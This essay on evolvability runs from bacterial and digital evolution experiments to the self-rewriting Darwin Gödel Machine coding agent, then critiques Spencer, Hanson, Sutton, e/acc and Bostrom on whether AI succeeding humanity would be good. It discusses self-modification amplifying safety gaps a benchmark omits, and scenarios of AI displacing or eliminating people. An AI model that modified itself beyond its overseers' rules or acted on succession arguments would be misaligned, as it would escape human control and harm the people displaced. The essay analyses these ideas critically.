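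The difference is partly explained by a gene called *topA*, which affects how DNA coils and so how active many other genes are. Winners and losers had different mutations at adjacent positions in this gene. With the winners' version, a later mutation in another regulatory gene, *spoT*, brought a large benefit. The losers' version had given them a quick early gain, but with it the same *spoT* mutation had little or no effect. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 bacteria descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. The winners did not mutate faster. Four sequenced descendants of winners had gained 16 mutations in total, and four descendants of losers had gained 15.

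The winners' *topA* mutation by itself raised fitness by about 13% in the ancestral strain, which was enough for it to spread without any foresight. As a side effect, it also left the winners able to benefit from later mutations in *spoT*. Woods and colleagues call this second-order selection, because a trait spreads through the later mutations it makes possible. It depends on a large population, in which rival lineages coexist long enough for each to collect several useful mutations. If the population is too small, the early leader may take over before the others can catch up.

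### Survival of the flattest

A lineage's prospects also depend on how much mutations harm its descendants. Claus Wilke and his colleagues tested this in 2001 with self-copying computer programs that competed for processor time. According to Caltech, they took 40 ancestral programs and evolved two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the researchers had these programs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough. Its mutants still worked reasonably well, whereas many of the faster program's mutants did not.

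The earlier formula for a bell-shaped fitness peak, which Harris reviews, shows how the winner can change. With two dimensions, the growth factor depends only on the peak's height and on ν, the squared ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. Compare a peak of height 2 with a peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide:

| | Height 2, narrow | Height 1, wide |
|---|---|---|
| Large mutations: ν | 1 | 0.01 |
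| Large mutations: growth factor | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Mutations a tenth of that size: ν | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Mutations a tenth of that size: growth factor | 1.81 | 0.99 |

With large mutations, the population on the lower peak outcompetes the one on the higher peak. Both would shrink if nothing else changed, but the one on the higher peak would shrink faster. If they started at the same size, the population on the lower peak would be about 30 times as large after twenty generations at these rates. With small mutations, the population on the higher peak wins easily.

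Robustness of this kind differs from evolvability, because selection would have nothing to work on if mutations had no effect. But the two can occur together. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein produced variants that folded more reliably and tolerated mutations better. When the researchers then selected for a new colour, those variants evolved it sooner. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, found that laboratory enzymes evolved more robustness in a larger population than in a smaller one with the same mutation rate.

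Harris warns against applying the formula itself to AI systems that design their successors, because it assumes a mutation and its reverse are equally likely. His own model replaces the growth factor with a "lineage exponent", the long-run growth rate of all of a program's descendants.

### Bacteria that evolved a switch

In Lenski's flasks and Wilke's computer, lineages happened to differ in their prospects. A harder question is whether selection can build, step by step, a capacity to adapt, as it builds an eye. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested this in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* by requiring *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the species from the experiment with still and shaken vials, to keep switching between two forms. One form makes cellulose and grows as a mat at the surface, as wrinkly spreaders do, and the other makes no cellulose.

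Each lineage began a round as a single cell of one form and had three or six days, depending on the direction of the switch, to produce mutants of the other form. The researchers used one such mutant to start the next round, in which its descendants had to mutate back. If a lineage failed, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. The lineages were split into four groups of eight, and those within a group competed to survive and multiply, just as individual cells do within a vial.

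One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the successful lineages had lost part of their DNA repair machinery, which raised their mutation rates across the genome by factors of about 300 and 350. Over 80 switches, the remaining group evolved a more precise solution, coming to rely on one regulatory gene, and mostly on a stretch of seven DNA letters near its start. That gene eventually accounted for 59% of all the group's switches.

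Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters shifts everything after it out of step and disables the gene, which makes the cell produce cellulose. Removing the copy restores the gene and stops cellulose production. Repeated sequences also make the copying machinery slip, so a cell with several copies is more likely to gain or lose one. In the bacteria with the most copies, this gene gained or lost copies at about 10,000 times the original rate, while mutation elsewhere stayed normal. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

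Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of those failed the next day. The survivors had added copies instead. After ten switches, they carried eight extra copies on average, and some carried 16.

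When a lineage stopped making cellulose through the repeat, it carried additional mutations in 21% of cases, compared with 6% when it stopped through other mutations. Some of these additional mutations improved growth, which was a further benefit of the repeat. A lineage that switches early has time left in the round to adapt in other ways.

In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), Rainey describes the result as a glimpse of how evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The word "appears" matters because the bacteria faced the same two demands throughout, which made a genetic record of past demands a good guide to future ones. A third demand might have left the switch useless.

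Experiments with self-copying programs suggest that the ability to adapt to familiar changes is separate from the ability to adapt to new ones. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* that populations in changing environments became more evolvable in two ways. Some evolved genomes whose mutations tended to produce forms that had been useful before, which sped up adaptation to environments they had already met. Higher mutation rates sped up adaptation to entirely new environments. The bacterial switch resembles the genomes biased towards useful forms, and the broken DNA repair in the two other groups resembles the higher mutation rates.

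### What adaptability costs

In a stable environment, the ability to change is often a disadvantage. If every year is good, the specialist from the earlier example outnumbers the generalist by nearly 100 to 1 after five years. The specialist still outgrows the generalist in the long run if more than about 64% of years are good.

A smaller fitness disadvantage eliminates adaptability more slowly. With a disadvantage of 1% per generation, as calculated earlier, an adaptable type falls from half the population to about one part in 1,000 in 700 generations. A population of a million would still have about 1,000 adaptable individuals to take over when conditions changed, but a population of a few hundred would probably have none. After 1,400 generations, even the larger population would have only about one. How well adaptability survives therefore depends on how much it reduces fitness, the population's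 size and the time between changes.

Lenski's bacteria provide a real case of decay. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* tested strains that had evolved for 50,000 generations without antibiotics, and found that their built-in resistance to all four drugs had tended to decline. That doesn't prove that resistance reduced fitness, since an unused trait can also decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. Barnett's bacteria likewise kept only as much adaptability as they needed. When they had several days to switch, every lineage that gained extra repeats eventually fell back to a single copy. They accumulated many repeats only when they had to switch within a day.

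Fitter genotypes tend to gain less from further evolution, a pattern microbiologists call the "rule of declining adaptability". Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) found a version of it in *E. coli*, reported in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*. The initially fitter mutants acquired beneficial mutations more often, but each mutation brought a smaller gain.

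Evolution can still favour a high mutation rate in a constant environment if the population has much room left to improve. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that several of Lenski's populations evolved defective DNA repair and far higher mutation rates. Although most mutations are harmful or useless, a repair defect can spread along with the beneficial mutations it produces.

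### Selected for, or a by-product?

Biologists agree that lineages differ in evolvability, but not on whether selection produces those differences because they help lineages adapt or whether they are by-products of selection for something else. Sceptics argue that a mutation that improves future evolution usually has no immediate benefit, and may be harmful, so chance or selection will remove it before it becomes useful. Watson and colleagues add that without selection at some higher level, the changes evolution makes to an organism's development seem as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it. Wagner (2022), who takes seriously the idea that evolvability is an adaptation, conceded that there was still little experimental evidence for it.

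*Synthetic Approaches* treats the switch experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment does answer part of the sceptical argument. Every mutation on the way to the switch let cells take the form that was useful at the time, so none depended on a future benefit. Different mutations could produce the same change of form but leave lineages with different prospects. Competition then favoured the lineages whose earlier mutations made the next change of form easier.

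But the researchers supplied that competition themselves. They kept the lineages apart, alternated the same two demands and replaced every failure with a survivor. Without those replacements, all four groups would have died out early. Barnett and colleagues call the regime "contrived" and think such strict conditions are probably limited in nature. Their best natural parallel is disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly pass through small numbers of founding cells and face immune systems that attack whatever form they take. Many of these bacteria have similar genetic switches. The experiment shows that selection can produce evolvability when challenges recur and lineages compete as units. Only one group in four evolved the switch, which suggests that selection doesn't always produce evolvability even under those conditions. The bacterial parallel also shows that adaptability has little to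 do with moral quality, since the same capacity makes an infection harder to clear.

Some of the disagreement is about what "evolvability" means. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, list definitions that range from the variation a population already contains to its ability to generate more. Watson and colleagues doubt that evolvability has evolved when evolution finds organisms suited to a set of past environments, because ordinary adaptation does the same. By that standard, the bacterial switch would be an ordinary, though sophisticated, adaptation to an alternating environment.

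### A program that rewrites itself

Researchers have tried to use adaptable lineages to improve AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Only the code around the language model changes, such as the agent's editing tools and the order in which it works. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes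 a programming test and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in a sample from a benchmark called SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On a sample from a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
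|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive kept, but the starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive raised scores substantially, but only part of the gain came from variety. Without an archive, one bad change handicaps every later agent. Being able to return to the best earlier agent raised the SWE-bench score by 16.7 points, from 23.0% to 39.7%, and much of that gain came from undoing mistakes. Letting weaker agents have offspring as well added another 10.3 points. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 16 and 8 points, but the sample had only 50 problems, so 8 points means four more solved. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes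 it less likely that its result was a fluke.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent resembles the history of Lenski's eventual winners. At rounds 4 and 56, agents in that lineage scored worse than their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. The lineage would have died out under a rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far.

The improvements carried over unevenly to new conditions. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the agent evolved on Polyglot a different model, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. They interpret the results as evidence of general improvement, which the results for the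 agent evolved on SWE-bench support much better than those for the agent evolved on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues measured their SWE-bench scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024 and effectively retired in February 2026. OpenAI said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests. This undermines the absolute scores more than the comparisons between versions of the agent, which used the same language model and the same benchmark.

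People decided what counted as success in this experiment and wrote the rule that kept weaker agents available as parents. The agents could not change that rule. As in *Digital Red Queen*, variety helped the search, but the rule, rather than competition, preserved it. The system also did not select for anything the benchmark left out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits a property such as safety, self-modification could make the resulting problems worse with each generation.

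Later systems have moved closer to selecting for evolvability directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A breeder who uses this method can favour an agent with a mediocre score because its descendants do well, whereas natural selection makes that kind of choice only after the descendants have competed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems that let agents rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves.

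## Spencer, Huxley and the accelerationists on whether the results of selection are good

Selection can spread a happier type or a more miserable one, depending on whether happier individuals have more offspring or fewer. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", believed that evolution tends to improve life. The biologist Thomas Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, denied that surviving had anything to do with being better. Several writers who would welcome AI as humanity's successor have since taken positions close to Spencer's, and they face many of the same objections.

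### Spencer's argument for progress

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer traced the evolution of conduct, which he defined as actions adjusted to ends. A microscopic creature that swims at random survives only while it happens to find food and avoid predators. An elephant lives far longer because it can find food from a distance and escape or fight. Better adjustment can also increase the breadth of life, meaning how much of it fits into a given time. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does much more in the same period. Spencer therefore estimated life by multiplying its length by its breadth.

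Spencer argued that conduct remains imperfectly evolved as long as one creature can achieve its ends only by thwarting another, as a hawk does when it feeds small birds to its young. In his view, the most evolved conduct lets everyone pursue their ends without hindering others, and includes mutual help. He thought only permanently peaceful societies could reach it.

Spencer saw that this needed a further premise, because more life is better only if life is worth living. He thought optimists and pessimists both judged that by whether life brings more pleasant feeling than painful. At its strongest, his argument is that evolution makes lives longer and fuller, that such lives contain more pleasure than pain, and that pleasure is good.

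The claim about evolution is the weakest part. Many parasites have become simpler over time, and natural selection has no general tendency towards peace. Spencer expected people to grow into a peaceful society partly because he thought children inherit habits their parents acquired, which biologists no longer believe. He also drew a political lesson that doesn't follow. *Jungle versus Garden* summarises it as the view that no government interferes with competition among living things, so none should interfere with competition among people.

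### Huxley's reply

Huxley had been criticising Spencer's politics since 1871. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015) quotes an essay in which he compared nature to a gladiators' show where the strongest, swiftest and most cunning live to fight another day. He gave his fullest answer later, in an 1893 Oxford lecture.

Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics*, blamed much of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. If it grew hotter, only tropical creatures might survive in the Thames valley. Neither change would make the survivors better. In the introduction he added in 1894, he wrote that survivors are the best adapted to current conditions and "in that respect, and only in that respect, the fittest".

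Huxley also answered those who derived morality from the evolution of moral feelings. He agreed that these feelings had probably evolved, but said that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing how both evolved gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by checking the struggle for existence. He called this the ethical process, and said it aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He also doubted that competition in Victorian Britain was natural selection. He estimated that at most 5% of the population was destitute, and noted that the destitute usually had children before hardship killed them and multiplied faster than the rich. Wealth was therefore a poor measure of biological fitness.

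Huxley wanted people to fight the process that produced them. He called this an apparent paradox, and conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution. There is no contradiction, because evolution can produce both an impulse and the ability to resist it, as it did with hunger and the foresight that lets people diet. But he overstated his case when he said that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what succeeds in the struggle for existence, since cooperation often succeeds.

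### Cooperation in nature

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that the most sociable species tend to be the most successful. The book began as a reply to Huxley's essay comparing the animal world to a gladiators' show. In Siberia, Kropotkin had looked for bitter competition between animals of the same species and rarely found it. He saw animals struggling, often together, against snow, frost and flood. He also described pelicans that fish in a line and drive their prey towards the shore, and horseshoe crabs in the Brighton aquarium that spent hours trying to turn over a companion stuck on its back.

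Kropotkin's examples refute the idea that selection always rewards ruthlessness. They don't show that selection rewards kindness in general, because animals may cooperate only with certain others, or in order to attack.

The American evolutionary biologist George Williams thought that Huxley had been too gentle with nature. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, describes natural selection as "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness". When one animal helps another, he looks for one of three explanations:

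- Kinship. Helping a relative can spread the helper's own genes. William Hamilton's rule is that selection favours the help if $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ the cost to the helper and $r$ their degree of relatedness. A daughter has an $r$ of 0.5 and a nephew 0.25, so food given to a nephew must do him more than twice as much good as it would do a daughter.
- Manipulation. An anglerfish gets a smaller fish to swim into its jaws by displaying a lure.
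- Reciprocity. Two hyenas hunting together are more than twice as likely to take a wildebeest calf from its mother as one hunting alone, and both eat. Such arrangements need some protection against animals that take the benefit without contributing.

In several ground-living rodents, for instance, the animals that give most of the alarm calls are those likely to have close kin nearby.

Williams concludes that nature is grossly immoral, a stronger claim than Huxley's "moral indifference". He contrasts lightning, which kills by accident, with a rattlesnake, whose weapons are adapted to producing victims. He calls nature immoral in the sense that a pacifist calls war immoral, because it systematically produces repugnant results whether or not anyone intends them. Cobb (1988), in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, answered that moral judgments of nature are out of place, and that people should extend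 their concern for kin to all humanity. In his *Reply to Comments* (1988), Williams accepted the call for wider sympathy and rejected only the idea, which he found in nearly all his critics, that evolution is in some sense consistently good.

Williams is convincing about results of selection such as infanticide and cannibalism, which he says Huxley knew little about. His talk of selfishness is less convincing as a moral charge, because "genetic selfishness" doesn't make a motive selfish. A mother may feed her child out of love even though her genes spread as a result.

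### From "is" to "ought"

Even if Kropotkin had been right and kindness always won, winning would not be what made it good. David Hume observed in 1740 that moral writers often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. To get from "AI systems will outcompete people" to "people should welcome them", an argument needs a further premise, such as "whatever wins deserves to be welcomed", and that premise has to be defended.

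The philosopher G. E. Moore applied a related objection to Spencer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that goodness is a simple property that non-moral terms cannot define, and he called attempts to define it that way the naturalistic fallacy. If "good" meant "more evolved", it would make no sense to ask whether more evolved conduct is good, yet people understand the question and disagree about the answer.

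Moore (1903), in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, admits that Spencer was usually a hedonist, who judged conduct by pleasure, but finds him inconsistent. Spencer thought more life was better provided that it contained a surplus of pleasure. Moore replied that a smaller quantity of more intense life might contain more pleasure. To use invented numbers, 1,000 lives with a surplus of 1 each total 1,000, while 100 lives with a surplus of 20 each total 2,000. A hedonist has to prefer the 100 lives, so anyone who prefers the 1,000 must value the quantity of life for itself.

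Moore rejected the view that we ought to move in the direction of evolution because it is the direction of evolution. Under other conditions, he added, the same natural laws could lead to the extinction of humanity. He accepted that evolution may have been an improvement on the whole, but establishing this requires an independent standard of value, and past improvement doesn't make every later change an improvement. He also accepted that the theory of evolution may help people find out what they can achieve and how.

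Later philosophers have answered that a question can be open even when the two things it asks about are identical. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before they knew that it was. So goodness might still be a natural property. But that reply gives no reason to think the property is fitness, and Huxley's lichens suggest that it isn't.

Three claims often travel together in this debate:

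- **Selection produces good outcomes.** This is a prediction, which needs evidence as well as a separate standard of goodness. In the terms of the Price equation, it says that value and reproduction covary positively.
- **Whatever selection produces is good by definition.** No evidence could count against this claim, since a world of lichens would be good if lichens won.
- **Variety or adaptability is itself valuable.** This is a moral view. Someone could hold it while believing that selection usually destroys variety.

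In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a "principle of maximum diversity", that the laws of nature and the initial conditions make the universe as interesting as possible. He counted comet impacts, plagues and death among the challenges that keep life from stagnating, and accepted that some of them end in tragedy. His principle is a speculation about how the universe is. To treat diversity as a goal, one must also assume that a more interesting universe is a better one.

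Valuing diversity for its own sake is a respectable view, and many people would regret the loss of a species or a language even if it harmed nobody. But the view is hard to accept without limits, because a new strain of plague also adds diversity. Adaptability is even less plausible as something to value for its own sake, since it mainly helps its possessor to persist, and its worth therefore depends on whether the possessor is worth keeping. The value of diversity also does not favour replacing people with AI, because a world with both would be more varied than one with only AI.

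### Moravec and Hanson on AI as offspring

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of AI as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence within a century, and thought culture could then continue without human genes. Humanity would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents. Moravec thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the detailed workings of individual minds.

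His confidence rests on a theory of personal identity. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, checking at each stage that the patient notices no difference. If the patient survives, personal identity depends on the pattern of the mind rather than the material. The argument doesn't use selection, and many philosophers find it plausible. But it supports moving people into machines more than it supports letting machines replace them. Holding a record of a person's life doesn't preserve the person, whether the holder is a machine or a biographer.

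The economist Robin Hanson took up Moravec's phrase in his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). In its central passage, reproduced in the blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", so fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He writes that natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even those who differ greatly from oneself.

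Two steps are doubtful. First, parental instincts evolved because they spread genes, and AI systems carry none of ours. Their $r$ in Hamilton's rule is zero, so selection would never favour a sacrifice for their sake, however large the benefit to them. According to the blog post, Hanson confuses cultural with genetic inheritance. Hanson can reply that AI inherits mind and culture from us, as the phrase "mind children" implies. But then we can no longer infer how to treat AI from the evolution of parental instincts, and Hanson needs a separate reason to value cultural descendants. Second, even if selection did favour siding with AI, an evolutionary mistake need not be a moral one. Otherwise, people who choose to have no children would be making a moral mistake.

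Hanson has a better argument, which appeals to consistency. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* warned that superhuman AI might destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. In a 2012 comment on it, Hanson quoted the warning with "descendants" in place of "AI". It still made sense, and he concluded that the details about AI were mostly irrelevant. Every generation risks losing out to successors with different values, and faster change widens the gap between generations that live at the same time.

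Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before. After 14 generations, less than half of the original values remain. That takes 350 years with human generations of 25 years, but seven years if a new generation of AI appears every six months. Anyone who accepts the slower change but dreads the faster one has to explain why the speed matters.

One explanation is that the people who hold the old values would still be alive. A reader commenting on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* made a similar point, that human generations have differed in their values but seldom had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. The reader added that if Hanson thinks AI wouldn't want to do so either, he is disputing a fact about AI rather than a principle. That seems right. Consistency requires people to judge AI and human descendants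 by the same standard, and a generation that murders its predecessors fails that standard whether it is human or AI.

In a more recent interview, Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson says that any successor to humanity must be adaptable. This is hard to dispute as a condition for survival, because a civilisation that cannot cope with change will eventually lose whatever it valued. But a cruel civilisation could be as adaptable as a kind one.

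### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, makes a similar case. In *The future of AI*, a talk in February, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said it should therefore "be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

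He gave his reasons for the prediction in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide its course, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. The last of these is a claim about which agents selection will favour. Sutton allowed that the successors might be enhanced humans, and that the results could be good or bad.

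Inevitability matters morally, because nobody can have a duty to prevent what they cannot prevent, but it is no reason for pride. Doctors try to postpone death and make it less painful even though it is inevitable. Likewise, if some kind of succession is coming, people may still be able to influence when it comes and what the successors are like.

Sutton does offer moral premises, but they are separate from his prediction. He told Patel that designing minds is a great achievement and one of the major stages in the history of the universe. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he also expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with his admission that succession could go badly. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as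 slaves. That may well be true if such systems have interests, but it would be an argument for sharing the world with them, which doesn't require handing it over.

He comes closest to valuing variety in his politics. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports his argument for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Williams's account of reciprocity suggests that such cooperation has a limit, since animals cooperate when each has something to offer and none gains by cheating. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that people would have nothing to offer that superhuman machines couldn't produce more effectively themselves. Economists would point out that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, but those gains don't guarantee the weaker side enough to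 live on or protect it from theft.

### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its main theoretical statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter driven by an outside energy source can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. The *Notes* infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency, and urge people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up.

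*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces the claim to *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, a paper by England and two colleagues. The physics behind it compares the probabilities that a driven system will go from a state $a$ to a state $b$ or to a state $c$ in a given time. In simplified form,

$$\frac{P(a \to b)}{P(a \to c)} = \frac{P_{\text{rev}}(b \to a)}{P_{\text{rev}}(c \to a)} \times \frac{\langle e^{-Q/k_BT}\rangle_{a \to c}}{\langle e^{-Q/k_BT}\rangle_{a \to b}}$$

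Here $P_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability of the return trip when the driving force runs backwards, $Q$ is the heat released on the way, $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The angle brackets stand for an average over the possible routes.

The heat factor is exponential. If every route to $b$ releases 10 units of heat, measured in multiples of $k_BT$, and every route to $c$ releases 5, that factor favours $b$ by about 148 to 1. But the odds also depend on how likely the return trips are, because a low barrier between two states makes travel easy in both directions. If the return from $c$ is 1,000 times as likely as the return from $b$, the system is about seven times as likely to end up in $c$, even though the route to $c$ releases less heat. The physics therefore doesn't imply that the most dissipative future is the most likely, and nobody has calculated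 these probabilities for an economy.

Dissipation is also a poor guide to what e/acc admires, since a forest fire releases in hours energy that the trees stored over decades. A defender can reply that a civilisation able to spread among the stars will eventually use far more energy than any fire, but that wouldn't make energy use good. A comment under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. He may be right about the chemistry, but that gives him no reason to let her die. Campaigning for acceleration is also unnecessary if physics already makes it overwhelmingly likely, and if people can stop it, calling it the universe's will is misleading.

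The *Notes* also argue for variety, citing Fisher's fundamental theorem to conclude that free markets adapt better than central control because they preserve variance. But the theorem concerns variance in fitness, which is different from diversity. Ten equally fit types have zero variance in fitness, while a population in which half the members leave two offspring each and the rest leave none has a variance of 1. Selection also tends to use up this variance. The *Notes* argue more convincingly that regulators have incomplete information and that experiments reveal things planners would miss. On that argument, though, variety is a means, and its value depends on what the market rewards.

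Elsewhere the *Notes* do rely on a value, when they speak of spreading "the light of consciousness" beyond Earth. They dismiss the worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences might take over, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. This amounts to claiming that selection produces good outcomes. Evidence could support or undermine that claim, but the *Notes* offer none. Nick Bostrom has argued that competition could eliminate consciousness instead. If he were right, anyone who cared about consciousness would have a strong reason to resist the process that e/acc wants to accelerate.

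### Favouring one's own kind

Defenders of succession often answer that their critics simply favour their own species. The *Notes* call it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist on the human form, and predict that people will one day see this attitude much as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humanity would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree. But mammals, including people, also owe their success partly to the asteroid that wiped out most dinosaurs, and that doesn't make another impact desirable.

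The charge of favouritism is fair against someone who would prefer any human future to any AI future, however miserable the people or happy the machines. Most critics don't hold that view. Patel argued to Sutton that if the next generation were going to be Nazis, people would worry about handing power to them, even though they would be human. A critic who would object to cruel successors and accept kind ones, whether human or AI, is applying a moral standard. A moderate preference for one's own side isn't obviously wrong either, since few people think parents should care equally about all children.

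A subtler version of the charge is that evolution gave people a distrust of strangers, so their unease about AI deserves little weight. This version avoids Moore's objection. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists in ethics can now claim that their challenge depends neither on defining a moral concept nor on inferring what people ought to do from the course of evolution. But the same suspicion applies equally to the instinct to favour one's descendants, on which Hanson relies, and Huxley's remark about the thief and the philanthropist applies to both instincts.

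The accusation also assumes that minds deserve equal concern whatever their origin. That may be the best principle anyone has brought to the debate, and it would forbid both cruelty to AI systems and indifference to the people they might displace. But it doesn't come from evolutionary theory, and Williams found nothing like the Golden Rule in living nature.

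## Bostrom's argument that competition could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that competition could eliminate consciousness. He argued that a civilisation could keep growing richer and more intelligent while losing everything that makes life worth living.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues against a view he calls Panglossian, after Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution will probably lead somewhere good because it has done so until now. Life on Earth has gone from simple replicators to conscious animals, and in the past few centuries people have become longer-lived, richer and better informed.

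His first objection is that this record may be due to luck. Suppose that life dies out early on all but one in a million of the planets where it begins. Anyone able to ask the question lives on one of the exceptions and finds a long history of success. They would find the same history if success were almost inevitable, so they can't tell from it which kind of universe they live in. But the objection covers only the progress that had to happen before anyone could ask. It doesn't cover the rise in life expectancy since 1800, for example, because people would have been around to notice if that hadn't happened.

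Bostrom spends most of the paper on his second objection, that the causes of past progress may stop operating. Evolution produced consciousness, humour and love because they, or traits that came with them, helped our ancestors reproduce. In terms of the Price equation, consciousness, humour and love covaried positively with fitness, and that covariance can become negative when the environment changes.

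### Two ways to lose what matters

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains that people could copy like any other program.

In the first scenario, uploads gradually outsource their own minds. An upload that is bad at arithmetic buys time on a specialist module, then later uses another to put its thoughts into words and a third to run its life. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they produce less and become less competitive. In the end the economy might consist of modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious.

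Bostrom thinks a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he doesn't object to machines as such. He fears a society with immense wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He admits that the most efficient unit might resemble a whole human mind, since modules might work well only with others tailored to fit them, but he sees no good reason to be confident of that. The scenario therefore depends on whether consciousness does something that unconscious parts couldn't do as efficiently, and nobody knows whether it does.

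In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People play games, make art, fall in love and talk to friends partly because enjoying these things was useful to their ancestors. If nonstop dull, repetitive work turns out to be more productive, competition will favour minds that do nothing else.

### The argument step by step

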